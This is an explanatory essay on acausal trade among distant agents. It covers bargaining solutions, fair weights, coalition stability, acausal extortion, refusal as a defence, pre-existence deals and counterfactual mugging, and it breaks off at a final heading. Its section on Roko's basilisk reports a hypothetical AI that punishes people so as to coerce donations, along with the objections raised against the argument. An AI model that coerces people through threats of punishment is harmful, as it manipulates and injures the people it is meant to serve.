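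In 1950, John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each gets without trade. This outcome is called the Nash bargaining solution. Here the gains are 5 − *s* for Alice and 2√*s* − √10 for Bob. With *r* = √*s*, the product is (5 − *r*²)(2*r* − √10), which is largest when 6*r*² − 2√10 *r* − 10 = 0. This gives an *r* of about 1.92 and an *s* of about 3.69. Alice and Bob each spend about 1.85 units on Bob. Alice gets about 11.31 and Bob gets about 3.84.

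### Why everyone needs the same weights

Alice and Bob could reach the same outcome if each maximised Alice's utility plus *w* times Bob's. A unit spent on Bob lowers Alice's utility by 1, so it is worthwhile as long as it raises Bob's by more than 1/*w*. Each person reaches that limit after spending *w*²/2 units on Bob. With a weight of about 1.92, each spends 1.85 units.

The agents waste part of the gains if they use different weights. Suppose Alice gives Bob's utility a weight of 1 and Bob gives it a weight of 3. Alice spends 0.5 units on Bob and he spends 4.5 on himself, which gives Alice a utility of 10 and Bob a utility of 4. If each spent 2.25 units on Bob, they would get 10.5 and 4.24. In the first case, the last bit Alice spends on Bob adds three times as much to his utility per unit as the last bit he spends on himself. Both could gain if she spent a little more on him and he spent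 a little less on himself.

Treutlein proves this more generally for additive utility. If all the agents maximise the same weighted sum of utilities, with positive weights, the result is Pareto optimal. If the agents' options also vary smoothly, agents with different weights can't reach a Pareto optimal result. Oesterheld had already argued in 2017 that everyone should maximise the same impartially weighted sum to get the full gains from trade. He was moderately confident that weights biased towards an agent's own goals would lose some of the gains, but he had no formal proof.

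A result that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi explains why the compromise should be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. If the compromise ranks one option at least as high as another whenever every agent does, it must be equivalent to maximising some such sum. But this condition allows almost any weights, so an agent could satisfy it by giving all the weight to itself.

Even the right weights may not settle what each agent should do. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three people with different tastes share strawberry and vanilla cake, and each person's utility rises in proportion to the amount of each flavour they receive. They can redistribute the cake so that everyone gains. But the weighted sum of their utilities is highest when each flavour goes entirely to the person whose weighted value for it is greatest, so at least one of the three gets nothing unless two or more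 people tie exactly for a flavour. In a tie, the sum is the same however the tied people divide that flavour.

Treutlein shows that harm can result when several combinations of actions lead to the same agreed outcome. Suppose each of two agents can produce any combination of utilities that adds up to 1, including combinations that hurt one of them, and both get 0 without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution gives them 1 each. One agent might aim for this by producing 2 for itself and −1 for the other, expecting the other to do the reverse. If the other instead produces 0.5 for each, the totals are 2.5 and −0.5. Producing 0.5 for each is the obvious focal point. Treutlein also expects such cases to be rare, because the rates at which the two agents can trade one utility for the other must match exactly over a whole range of options.

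### Putting utilities on one scale

A utility function has no natural scale. If we doubled all of Bob's utilities, they would still represent the same preferences, but his goal would count twice as much in a sum. With the scales used so far, equal weights would lead Alice and Bob to spend only 0.5 units each on Bob. Alice would get 14 and Bob would get 2, so he would be worse off than without a deal. If we multiplied Bob's utilities by ten, equal weights would give him all 15 units and leave Alice with nothing.

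One way to put utility functions on a common scale is to set each agent's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Oesterheld rejects this because it can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a compromise. A millionaire who gave equal weight to a beggar's preferences would devote half of his resources to them and get little back. The problem can also arise between agents with equal resources. Suppose one agent cares mainly about an outcome that can hardly ever be achieved, while another divides all outcomes into good and bad. Most decisions can move the second agent from 0 to 1 but can barely change the first agent's score, so the second agent's preferences nearly always prevail.

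Oesterheld proposes instead to choose the weights so that everyone expects the same gain from the compromise. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* describes the same ideal, perhaps with the gains adjusted for each agent's power. With the present scales, Alice and Bob would each spend 2.05 units on Bob and gain about 0.89. But comparing their gains still requires a common scale, and any deal that benefits both could count as giving equal gains if the scale were chosen to suit it. Oesterheld acknowledges the problem but points out that a mistake does less harm here, because everyone still gains something.

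He also mentions variance normalisation as a promising line of research. This method rescales the utility functions to have equal variance across the possible outcomes, which under certain assumptions gives everyone the same voting power. Treutlein objects that it can leave an agent worse off than no deal would, and a rational agent would then refuse to take part. In his example, maximising the normalised sum gives one player −1 instead of the 0 it would have had alone. The example is weaker than it could be, because no arrangement gives this player more than 0, so no deal could have attracted it.

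The objection also applies to Alice and Bob, even though some deals would benefit both. If we treat every way of dividing each person's resources as equally likely, the variance is about 10.42 for Alice's utility and 1.67 for Bob's. To equalise them, we multiply Bob's utility by the square root of 10.42/1.67, which is 2.5. With that weight, each spends 3.125 units on Bob. He gets 5, but Alice gets only 8.75, compared with 10 if she had kept everything.

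Alice would therefore like to add the utilities as they stand, while Bob would like to equalise the variances first. If either picks a rule for this reason, they can't expect the other to pick the same one. CLR calls a related mistake "superrationalizing", or following a different rule from the one you think you are following. For example, people whose priorities are widely shared may settle for a crude rule, such as helping whatever benefits many value systems, and assume everyone else will do the same. But they accept the crude rule only because it suits them, and people whose goals are unusual and hard to serve may adopt a rule that favours obscure goals instead.

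### The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

Bargaining theorists often start from axioms that any reasonable solution should satisfy, and then work out which solutions satisfy them. Treutlein lists four:

- Everyone gets at least as much as they would without a deal.
- The outcome is Pareto optimal.
- Changing the scale of anyone's utility function makes no difference.
- Swapping the players' names makes no difference.

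Several solutions satisfy these four axioms. Only the Nash solution also satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the choice to stay the same if we remove some of the options that weren't chosen. Treutlein prefers a different fifth axiom, proposed by Terje Lensberg in 1988, that also singles out the Nash solution. It requires that if we fix some players' payoffs at what the solution gives them and let the others bargain again over what remains, the others arrive at the same payoffs as before.

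Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival solution in 1975 based on a different axiom, monotonicity, under which an agent should not end up with less when better outcomes become possible for it and everybody else's best outcome stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves every agent the same fraction of the way from its disagreement payoff to its best possible payoff. Alice's best is 15 and Bob's is 7.63, each reached if both agents spend everything on that person's goal. Each can go about 19% of the way. The table compares the results of the rules.

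| Rule | Each spends on Bob | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | Alice 0, Bob 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Nash solution | 1.85 | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 2.02 | 10.96 | 4.02 |
| Equal gains on the present scales | 2.05 | 10.89 | 4.05 |
| Sum after equalising ranges | 1.93 | 11.14 | 3.93 |
| Sum after equalising variances | 3.125 | 8.75 | 5.00 |
| Sum without rescaling | 0.5 | 14 | 2.00 |

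Equalising the ranges works well here, but nothing guarantees that it will in other cases. Another rule, which Armstrong suggested in 2013, sets each agent's disagreement payoff to 0 and its best possible payoff to 1, then maximises the sum. Treutlein rejects it because it doesn't guarantee gains for everyone. Bob, for example, would get only 2.24, less than he gets alone.

Supporters of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution consider it fairer because an agent with better possibilities gets more. Treutlein disagrees. He thinks splitting gains equally makes sense when the agents share a currency such as money, but not when their utilities have no common unit. He also objects to how the solution treats agents with the same goal. Suppose two of three agents share a goal, and the three have one unit of surplus to divide between the two goals. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the shared goal half,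 while the Nash solution gives it two-thirds because it maximizes the product of the agents' gains, which counts that goal once for each agent who holds it.

For T and S, it matters more which solution a stranger would find. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution is the better focal point because it is simple and several different sets of axioms lead to it. Models of actual bargaining also lead to it. In one, two players take turns making offers, with some risk at each step that talks will break down. As that risk approaches zero, the result approaches the Nash solution. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has some support of this kind too, but extending it to more than two players requires axioms that Treutlein finds contrived. His Google Scholar searches also consistently found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

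The number of papers is weak evidence about other civilisations. Treutlein admits that Nash is famous and that his solution was published first. The papers also all come from economists on one planet who read each other's work. Treutlein assumes that if you look for plausible axioms and find them, similar agents will look for and find the same ones. He calls this a judgement of psychological plausibility and leaves open whether anyone can justify it rigorously.

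*acausal trade naturally results in the nash bargaining*, a LessWrong post, reaches the same solution by assuming that acausal trade obeys supply and demand. In its example, one AI wants apples and another wants oranges. The first can give up 3 apples to make 4 oranges, and the second can give up 3 oranges to make 4 apples, so both gain from a swap if each is confident enough that the other exists. The market analogy gives the Nash solution some independent support, but buyers and sellers in a real market can see prices and adjust to them, while T and S could only work out what the price would have been.

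They would also have to agree on which version of the solution to use. If T and S exist with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the ordinary Nash solution has T give about 0.32 and S about 0.50, for expected gains of 0.050 and 0.127. In 1972 Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a version for players who are unsure of each other's types, which weights each type's gain by its prior probability. If we likewise weight T's and S's gains by their probabilities of existing, T gives 0.28 and S gives 0.58, for gains of 0.077 and 0.055. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also has variants. In one, each agent's best possible payoff is the most it could get from a deal that leaves the other no worse off. Alice and Bob then get 11.30 and 3.85, almost the same as under the Nash solution.

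Agents who follow different rules may lose little if the rules are similar. If Alice follows the Nash solution and Bob follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in the table, they get 11.13 and 3.93 and waste almost nothing. But if Alice equalises variances while Bob follows the Nash solution, she gets 10.03 and loses nearly all of her gain. Treutlein leaves open how much agents would lose in general by choosing different solutions.

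### What counts as having no deal

Both solutions start from the disagreement point, which in ordinary bargaining is what happens if the talks fail. T and S have no talks, so it isn't clear what they should compare a deal with. Oesterheld mentions that an agent could compare the compromise with a world in which nobody compromises, with what it should expect if it defects, or with a compromise among all the others that leaves it out.

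The most natural choice for the outcome without a deal is that every agent serves only its own goals, which is what Treutlein expects if their decisions don't depend on each other. In 1953 Nash proposed an alternative, the threat point, where each player chooses what it will do without a deal so as to improve its bargaining position. Treutlein shows the difference with a game between two players, here called Carol and Dave. The first number in each cell is Carol's payoff.

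| | Dave cooperates | Dave serves himself | Dave punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Carol serves herself | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without the last column, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If both serve themselves, they get 3 each, and the Nash solution measured from that point gives them 4 each. But Dave can threaten to punish Carol if there is no deal. Carrying out the threat would reduce his own payoff from 3 to 2 and hers from 3 to −3. Measured from (−3, 2), the Nash solution gives Carol 2.5 and Dave 4.75. They get these payoffs if Carol always cooperates and Dave cooperates a quarter of the time and serves himself the rest. Carol is then worse off than if both had served themselves.

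Treutlein proves that this outcome is still a dependency equilibrium, so that concept doesn't rule it out. He gives two other reasons to doubt that threat points are appropriate: Dave must be able to commit to an act that hurts him too, and rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion. Nobody makes explicit threats in ECL, so he expects threats to matter even less there than in ordinary bargaining. But nobody makes explicit offers either, and he still thinks bargaining theory is relevant, so he treats the question as open. Alice and Bob avoid the problem because each already gives the other nothing when serving only themselves, and neither can harm the other.

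### Whether subgroups would break away

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions assume that either everyone accepts a deal or there is none. With three or more agents, some could make a separate deal and leave the others out. A division of the gains is stable if no subgroup could make all its members better off this way, and the set of stable divisions is called the core.

In one of Treutlein's examples, agents A and B can each produce

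- 3 units for itself;
- 2.5 units each for A and B; or
- 2 units for each of the three agents.

C can produce 3 units for itself or only 0.5 each for A and B. Without a deal, everyone gets 3. The Nash solution gives A and B 4.33 each and C 5.67, so the agent with the least to offer gains the most. But A and B can get 5 each if they deal only with each other, so they have a reason to leave the three-way deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same problem, because it also gives C the largest gain. A division that gives A and B 5 each and C 3 is stable.

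Treutlein proves that when utility is additive, there is always at least one stable division if a subgroup has to allow for the remaining agents choosing whichever efficient compromise among themselves is worst for it. This worst case doesn't include threats. If a subgroup can instead assume that everyone outside it will simply pursue their own goals, there may be no stable division.

He shows this with a second example. A can produce 5 units for itself, which also produces 5 for C. B is in the same position, and C produces 5 for itself. Without a deal, A and B get 5 each and C gets 15. If A and B instead both work on a goal they share, they get 8 each and C gets 5. A third option would give A and B 6 each and C 17, which is better for everyone than no deal. But A and B would still prefer their private arrangement, C won't accept less than 15 if it assumes that the others will otherwise serve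 themselves, and no outcome gives A and B 8 each and C 15.

Treutlein takes this as strong evidence against using self-serving behaviour as the disagreement point, because C can't count on getting 15 if A and B can cooperate without it. He suggests instead using the most an agent could secure if the others made whichever efficient compromises were worst for it. C's disagreement payoff then falls to 5, and the arrangement between A and B becomes a stable outcome. But this change doesn't always make the Nash solution stable. In the first example, everyone's disagreement payoff is still 3, so the Nash solution is still the division that A and B would abandon. How to choose a stable division remains an open problem.

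The possibility of leaving may also matter less to agents whose choices are correlated. Oesterheld argues that finding a trick for excluding others from the compromise is evidence that others are excluding you in some other way. A and B might keep C in the deal because they expect to be in C's position with some other group. This argument works only if their decision about C is correlated with that group's decision about them, and agents with a lot to offer may doubt that it is.

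Smaller groups may also be more practical. CLR points out that each additional value system reduces the attention the others receive, and that working out how to help obscure ones takes time. If four value systems shared one priority and four others shared a different one, each group could cooperate around its own. An agent with unlimited computing power would gain most by including everyone, but a limited agent may do better by focusing on values it understands well, especially if it expects others to do the same.

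### Agents with different ideas of fairness

An even split is the simplest focal point. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. A participant in the discussion of *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* suggests 50/50 as a focal point for acausal trade, since the other player probably has similar commitments and will reject anything much greedier. Another points out that if a single algorithm makes both players' decisions, it could just as well produce an 80/20 split. Even if the players reasoned separately, they would still have to choose what to maximise together. Alice and Bob also face the difficulty that "even" could mean equal spending, equal gains or equal progress towards their best outcomes.

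In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong expects large trade networks to include agents whose idea of a fair deal differs from the majority's. He argues that agents with the broadest ideas of fairness will probably belong to the largest networks but gain less from each other member.

Suppose an agent has 100 possible counterparts, and each exchange produces 10 units to divide. Sixty of the counterparts think each side should get 5, and the other forty think they should get 7 and leave the agent 3. If the agent insists on 5, it trades only with the sixty and gets 300 units. If it accepts as little as 3, it trades with all 100 and gets 420 units, an average of 4.2 from each.

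Tolerance can leave the agent worse off if others predict it. If the sixty moderate counterparts realised that the agent would settle for 3, they could all ask for 7, and it would get only 300 units from its hundred exchanges. The agent can protect itself by accepting the worse terms only some of the time. If it accepts a 7–3 split with a probability just below 5/7, a counterpart that asks for 7 can expect slightly less than 5, so moderate counterparts gain nothing by asking for more. The agent then gets about 386 units. This is less than it would get by always accepting if the moderates kept asking for 5, but more than it would get by refusing everyone who disagrees with it about what is fair.

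## Which preferences can be traded, and which invite threats?

Even agents with the same idea of a fair deal can trade only if each can do something the other wants. Alice and Bob could do this easily, because each could spend resources on the other's goal. Many preferences are much harder for a stranger to satisfy. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong describes what makes a utility function easy or hard to trade with, and which utility functions leave an agent open to extortion.

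### Preferences that a stranger can satisfy

Armstrong's ideal trade is between an agent T that likes staples and an agent S that likes green objects, since both can make green staples. Suppose T can make 100 plain staples or 99 green ones, while S can make 100 green objects of some other shape or 99 green staples. By making green staples, T gives up one staple for the chance of 99 more. If their choices are linked, T gains whenever the probability that S exists is above about 1%, compared with 10% in the exchange of time and space.

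Armstrong calls such utility functions almost independent, because raising one barely lowers the other. Two preferences can each be almost independent of a third without being independent of each other. For example, a staple can be green or blue, but an object that is green all over can't also be blue. A single object, such as a green, magnetic staple engraved with a prime number, may be able to satisfy a whole family of preferences.

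Widely shared preferences attract more trade, because more agents would do something in return for satisfying them. Suppose relieving pain would please six types of agent, each with a 10% chance of existing, while making staples would please only two such types. In Armstrong's model of gifts that serve several types at once, T should give 0.6 units of pain relief, for an expected gain of 0.18, or 0.2 units of staples, for an expected gain of 0.02. T's expected gain is nine times as large for pain relief, although only three times as many types want it, because of the double decrease.

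Simple preferences, such as the wish for as many green things as possible, are also easier for a stranger to guess. Agents are likely to think of them even if they start from different assumptions about what exists or learn different things from their own existence. A complicated preference can do nearly as well if others can easily deduce that it exists. For example, the biology behind an animal's dislike of injury is complicated, but S could work out that evolved agents tend to dislike being injured.

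Some simple preferences are still useless for acausal trade. Armstrong imagines an agent, T, that wants as many named nodes as possible in a network where every node stores the name of every other node. A neighbour could help T by connecting a thousand new nodes and sharing all the names. S, an agent in another universe, could build a network of a million nodes, but none of them would have the names of T's nodes, so T's network would be no larger. If T instead wanted as many such networks as possible, wherever they were, S could help.

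### Totals, averages and diminishing returns

How an agent combines what happens in different places also matters. Suppose S creates a person with a welfare of 5 in a universe that contains 99 other people. The table shows how much T's utility changes if T cares about total welfare, average welfare or the square root of the total.

| What T values | The others average 6 | The others average 4 |
|---|---|---|
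| The total | +5 | +5 |
| The average | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| The square root of the total | +0.10 | +0.13 |

An agent that values the total amount of something is the easiest to help, because S only has to make more of it. An agent that values the average loses when S adds something below that average, even a good life. If T cares about the average quality of staples and has made one perfect staple, every slightly worse staple from S lowers T's utility. Armstrong considers such preferences almost impossible to trade with, and thinks it is best if only one agent tries to satisfy them.

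S could still do some favours, such as improving the lives of people who would exist anyway or not creating people whose lives would be below average. But to know which lives would be below average, S would have to know the average across the whole universe. Improving a single life also hardly changes the average if there are very many people.

Diminishing returns are an intermediate case. Armstrong's example is an agent that counts unique flourishing humans and gives less weight to identical copies. Such copies become likely when agents create very large numbers of people. Suppose only 1,000 different people were possible, and 1,000 agents who couldn't coordinate each created one at random. They would produce about 632 different people on average, and another 1,000 agents would add only about 230 more.

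Treutlein's formula for expected gains, his result that everyone should use the same weights, and his guarantee of a stable division all assume additive utility. He acknowledges that this assumption excludes some notable value systems. If many distant agents value an average, or a good that adds less value the more of it the universe already contains, these results may not describe the trades open to them.

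### Opposed preferences

What S does far away can leave an agent that values the average worse off. Armstrong says a utility function has a negative side if a causally disconnected agent can lower it. If S's region contains no staples, S can't lower the utility of an agent that only counts staples, because the worst S can do is make none. An agent that wants as little pain as possible is more vulnerable, because S can cause pain.

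Two agents' utility functions are opposed if each agent would rather its trading partner maximised nothing than some mixture of the two functions. Suppose T wants as many green objects as possible and S wants as few as possible. If T's goal has weight *a* and S's has weight *b*, the mixture is (*a* − *b*) times the number of green objects. Maximising it means making green objects if *a* is larger and destroying them if *b* is larger, so one agent loses either way. If the weights are equal, the goals cancel out. An agent that wants green objects and one that wants blue objects are not opposed in this way, because neither minds what colour the other's objects are.

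Restraint may be the best thing that opposed agents can offer each other. Suppose T wants more green objects and S wants fewer. T can either make 10 green objects or use the same resources for something worth 3 to T that doesn't matter to S. S can either destroy 10 green objects in its own region or do something else worth 3 to itself. If both pursue their goals for green objects, each gains 10 from its own work and loses 10 from the other's, for a total of zero. If both hold back, each gets 3. If T assigns probability *q* to S existing, T can expect 10 − 10*q* without the deal, so restraint benefits T only if *q* is above 0.7.

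Restraint is more valuable when each agent's work harms the other more than it benefits the agent doing it. Armstrong mentions agents that both want humans to flourish, but one's idea of flourishing includes a condition the other regards as suffering. If T's and S's projects were each worth 10 to the agent doing them but harmed the other by 100, restraint would benefit T whenever *q* was above 0.07.

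### What a threat requires

T makes green objects because it wants them, so it gives something up when it agrees to stop. An extorter does harm, or threatens to, only so that someone will give it something to stop. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, from Tobias Baumann's website on risks of extreme suffering, has a simple example. Two people own $10,000 each. One has a button that would destroy all of the other's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. The possible outcomes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* are these:

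| | The threatener has | The target has |
|---|---|---|
| She makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| He pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| He refuses and she backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| He refuses and she presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

These payoffs meet the conditions Armstrong sets out in *Extortion and trade negotiations*. The threatener does best if the target pays, while the target would prefer no threat. Pressing the button leaves her worse off than backing down or making no threat. It also leaves the target worse off than no threat would have, which distinguishes extortion from ordinary bargaining, where traders only threaten to walk away. If she always carries out her threats, she gains $1,000 when a target pays and loses $500 when one refuses, so she comes out ahead only if more than a third of her targets pay.

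Causally disconnected agents can't deliver a demand or see whether anyone has met it. For S to threaten T, several more things would have to be true:

- S can lower T's utility by doing something in S's own region.
- S can predict whether T would do what S wants.
- T can work out that S might exist, what it wants, and whether it would really do the harm if T refused.
- T's choice depends on its prediction of S, and S's choice on its prediction of T.

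The last of these also makes trade possible. A causal decision theorist in T's position would ignore the threat, because giving in can't affect what S does. One in S's position would have no reason to carry it out.

Doubts about existence weaken threats as well as trades. Suppose T and S have the same payoffs as the two people in the table, and each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other exists. S gains 1,000 from T's compliance only if T exists, but loses 500 by carrying out a threat whether or not T exists. The threat is therefore worthwhile for S only if the probability that T would comply is above 5/6. T would certainly lose 1,000 by complying, but would risk losing 10,000 by refusing only if S exists. Even if S were sure to carry out the threat, T would only break even on average by giving in.

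Preferences that many agents share do better in trade, but their popularity has mixed effects on threats. S could pressure many agents at once by threatening to harm something they all value. But each might refuse in the hope that the others will comply, and an agent that complies may still suffer because others refused.

### Refusal as a defence

S loses something by carrying out a threat, and gains only if the threat makes T comply. If S predicts that T would refuse, it has no reason to make the threat. Soares and Fallenstein make this argument in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A blackmailer who can predict how agents respond will target only those who would pay. Someone who judges each act separately may reason that paying is bad but refusing is worse, and the blackmailer targets her because she reasons this way. An agent that chooses a policy refuses. In a sense, it acts as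 if it can't tell whether the threat is real or only part of the blackmailer's prediction of what it would do.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly predicting that an agent will pay. A policy of paying costs the agent $1,000, while a policy of refusing costs, on average, 0.0009 times the threatened damage, so refusing is better if the damage is less than about $1.1 million. Their functional decision theorist refuses even when she holds the blackmail letter and knows the blackmailer has made a mistake.

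This defence depends on accurate prediction. If the blackmailer mistook refusers for payers 10% of the time, refusing would be the better policy only if the damage was less than $10,000. S has to guess what T is like, so it could easily be wrong that often. But mistakes also harm S, so if S knew it predicted badly, it would have less reason to threaten anyone.

S may also have its own reason not to make threats. If its choices are correlated with those of other agents, its decision to threaten T is evidence that others will threaten S. Baumann suggests that an updateless agent might refuse to extort anyone, even when it could profit, because it could equally have been the target. In the example with the button, the two people's average gain is zero if the target pays. If he refuses and she presses the button, they lose an average of $5,250.

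Designers may also build some agents not to take part in acausal exchanges at all.

### Objections to relying on refusal

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz says that refusing to pay a blackmailer would be insane if $1 could save you from ruin. He assumes that the blackmailer predicts very reliably but not perfectly, and that you will never face such a choice again. He grants that refusers may rarely receive threats, but you have already received one. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also points out that a causal decision theorist would refuse to pay if she were proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, so the advantages of refusing don't show that functional decision theory is correct. His objection has less force for causally disconnected agents, because T never receives a letter and must decide without knowing whether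 S has chosen to harm it.

Even perfect prediction might not protect T from S's threat. Baumann thinks it is just as plausible that S would commit to carrying out the threat, and that T would predict this and give in. He sees no clear reason why better prediction should favour either side. If only one agent can predict well, some people argue that the other has the advantage, because it can commit first and rely on the better predictor to notice.

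For refusal to deter S, S's policy must also depend on T's. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that agents can count on this. T refuses no matter what S does because it doesn't want S to exploit it. By similar reasoning, S might insist on its demand no matter what T does.

The two would then be playing the game of chicken. In one version, a player who insists while the other yields gets 5, and the one who yields loses 1. If both yield, both get 0, and if both insist, each loses 100. A player should insist if they are more than about 95% sure that the other will yield, so if both are that confident, both insist. DiGiovanni argues that being updateless doesn't solve this problem, because each agent still avoids basing its choice on the other's demand, and the two may start with different expectations of each other.

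A softer policy is to yield just rarely enough that an insistent opponent does slightly worse than under a fair arrangement, much as an agent can accept a 7–3 split a little less than five times in seven. If a fair arrangement in this game would be worth 2 to each player, yielding 97% of the time leaves an insistent opponent with 1.85 on average. But this too deters only opponents who take the policy into account. DiGiovanni expects that intelligent agents will mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he doesn't think these arguments show that they will.

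T must also be able to distinguish a threat from an offer. One test is whether T would be better off if others knew that it never responded. T benefits from being known to ignore threats, because nobody would bother to make them, but it would miss out on beneficial trades if it were known to ignore offers too. The answer depends on what the other agent would do by default, and people often disagree about that. A photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and charges them for the photos seems to be a blackmailer. Armstrong asks whether this is still true if the couple appeared by chance in the background of a picture of someone else, and the photographer charges a reasonable fee for suppressing it.

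He observes that people often rely on shared norms to settle what counts as the default, but T and S have none. T's offer to stop making green objects is a trade if T would make them anyway, and extortion if T would make them only because S hates them. To tell which it is, S has to guess what T wants.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known supposed example of an acausal threat is Roko's basilisk, which a LessWrong user called Roko proposed in 2010. He argued that a future AI designed to carry out humanity's ideal wishes might punish people who had known about the dangers facing humanity but had not given all their spare money to reduce them. Fear of this punishment was supposed to make people donate before the AI existed, so that it would be built sooner. Roko meant this as an argument against building such an AI.

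According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, most users rejected the argument, objecting that once the AI existed, it would gain nothing by punishing people for what they had already done. Yudkowsky, who founded the site, pointed out that this objection relies on causal reasoning, which many arguments for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma also challenge. He added that the AI would do better if people believed the threat and it never used resources to carry it out. It would have a reason to carry out the threat only if people could predict it well enough to know whether it was bluffing. In 2014 he wrote that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to put themselves in that position even if they tried.

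Yudkowsky had deleted Roko's post and banned discussion of it for several years, which drew attention to the argument and led outsiders to think that LessWrong users believed it. He later said he had thought Roko was wrong but had worried that some variant might work. He also recommended accepting beneficial acausal trades and ignoring blackmail. The wiki article endorses committing to refuse blackmail, but notes that nobody has formally defined an equilibrium without it. Nor has anyone formally shown that the decision theories Roko relied on would lead an agent to give in to blackmail.

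*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong post for people distressed by the idea, argues that such threats don't work on humans, because someone who vaguely imagines a future AI isn't simulating it in enough detail to make a specific deal with it. One commenter agreed that this is probably true between humans and AIs, but still worried about what would happen after people develop advanced AI, when the argument would no longer apply.

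## Should an agent keep bargains with agents that never exist?

So far T has been unsure whether S exists. Suppose instead that T knows S doesn't exist, even in some distant region. A coin toss decided which of them would exist, and it landed heads, so only T does. If it had landed tails, S would have existed instead and could have made things T values.

If T trades only with agents that may exist, it will give S nothing, however likely S was to exist before the toss. But S and T might have agreed to help each other if they could have bargained before the toss. A pre-existence deal is a bargain that possible agents would have struck before any of them knew whether it would exist. If T should honour such deals, it owes something even to agents that it knows never existed.

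### Bargaining before anyone exists

In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong imagines a disembodied soul for each utility function. The souls negotiate before the universe begins, without knowing which agents it will contain. He compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it.

The souls could give every utility function equal weight. But then a utility function whose agent had a one in a trillion chance of existing would count as much as one whose agent was almost certain to exist, and it would suddenly lose all its weight if that chance fell to zero. Armstrong therefore prefers to weight each utility function by the probability, before anyone exists, that its agent will exist. If that probability is 0.8 for T and 0.2 for S, whichever of them exists maximises 0.8 times T's utility plus 0.2 times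 S's.

In the earlier model, where each further unit of help costs the giver more than the last, the rule works as follows:

- A unit for S adds 0.2 to the weighted sum, while each unit T loses subtracts 0.8. T therefore gives until another unit would cost it 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.
- S gives until another unit would cost it 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4.
- If T and S are equally likely to exist, their weights are equal, and each gives until another unit would cost it 1. This is true whether the probability is 0.5 or one in a million.

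The gifts in the last case don't shrink with the probability, so there is no double decrease. The table shows what each agent's goal gains if the two agents exist independently with the same probability. Each gives one unit and loses 0.5 by doing so.

| Existence probability | Average gain, judged before anyone exists | Expected gain, judged by an agent that exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
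| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.49 |

Before either agent exists, the expected gain from the bargain falls only in proportion to each agent's probability of existing. If that probability is 0.1, T's goal has a 10% chance of gaining one unit from S's gift and a 10% chance of losing 0.5 units through T's own gift. But once T exists, its goal is certain to lose 0.5 units if T keeps the bargain, and a gift from S is still unlikely.

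These figures assume that an agent's goal counts even in a world without the agent. If S never exists, T still makes things S would have wanted, although nobody wants them. If the souls counted a utility function only when its agent existed, the double decrease would return.

The prior-weighted rule can also be a bad bargain for the less likely agent. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, T's goal gains 0.775 on average, but S's loses 1.4, because S gives 4 units in the worlds where it exists. A soul that knew it represented S would refuse. A soul that didn't know which agent it represented, and thought it had an 80% chance of representing T, would accept, since 0.8 × 0.775 − 0.2 × 1.4 is 0.34. The rule therefore needs a veil that hides which agent a soul represents as well as which agents will exist.

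### Counterfactual mugging

The main support for honouring such deals comes from counterfactual mugging, where a predictor tosses a coin, asks for $100 on tails, and on heads gives $10,000 to those who would have paid. Vladimir Nesov's original post, *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), rules out several easy reasons to pay. The player hears of the game only after the coin has landed tails, so they could not have committed to paying beforehand. The predictor will never return. Nesov also asks readers to assume that the coin gives the same result in nearly all branches of the quantum multiverse, so no sizeable group of other selves collects the $10,000.

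According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing to pay, while updateless decision theory recommends paying. One commenter on Nesov's post defends paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. If the predictor then told you that you had missed $10,000 because you would have refused to pay on tails, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when the coin does land tails. Another commenter replies that heads and tails are no longer equally likely, because the coin has already landed.

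A third commenter gives a more ordinary example. A company has two $100 lottery tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Many people would feel they owed Bob $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 on average when he bought it. But people also repay a neighbour to keep his friendship and encourage similar favours, and neither reason applies to a predictor who will never return.

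There could also be a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay the first. If you might meet either, paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting the second is below about a third. Someone who has met the first predictor, and knows she is honest, has reason to think her much more likely than the second. T has met neither kind of agent, so it would have to work out from general principles that S would have rewarded agents that honour pre-existence deals and not agents that ignore them.

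### Insurance sold too late

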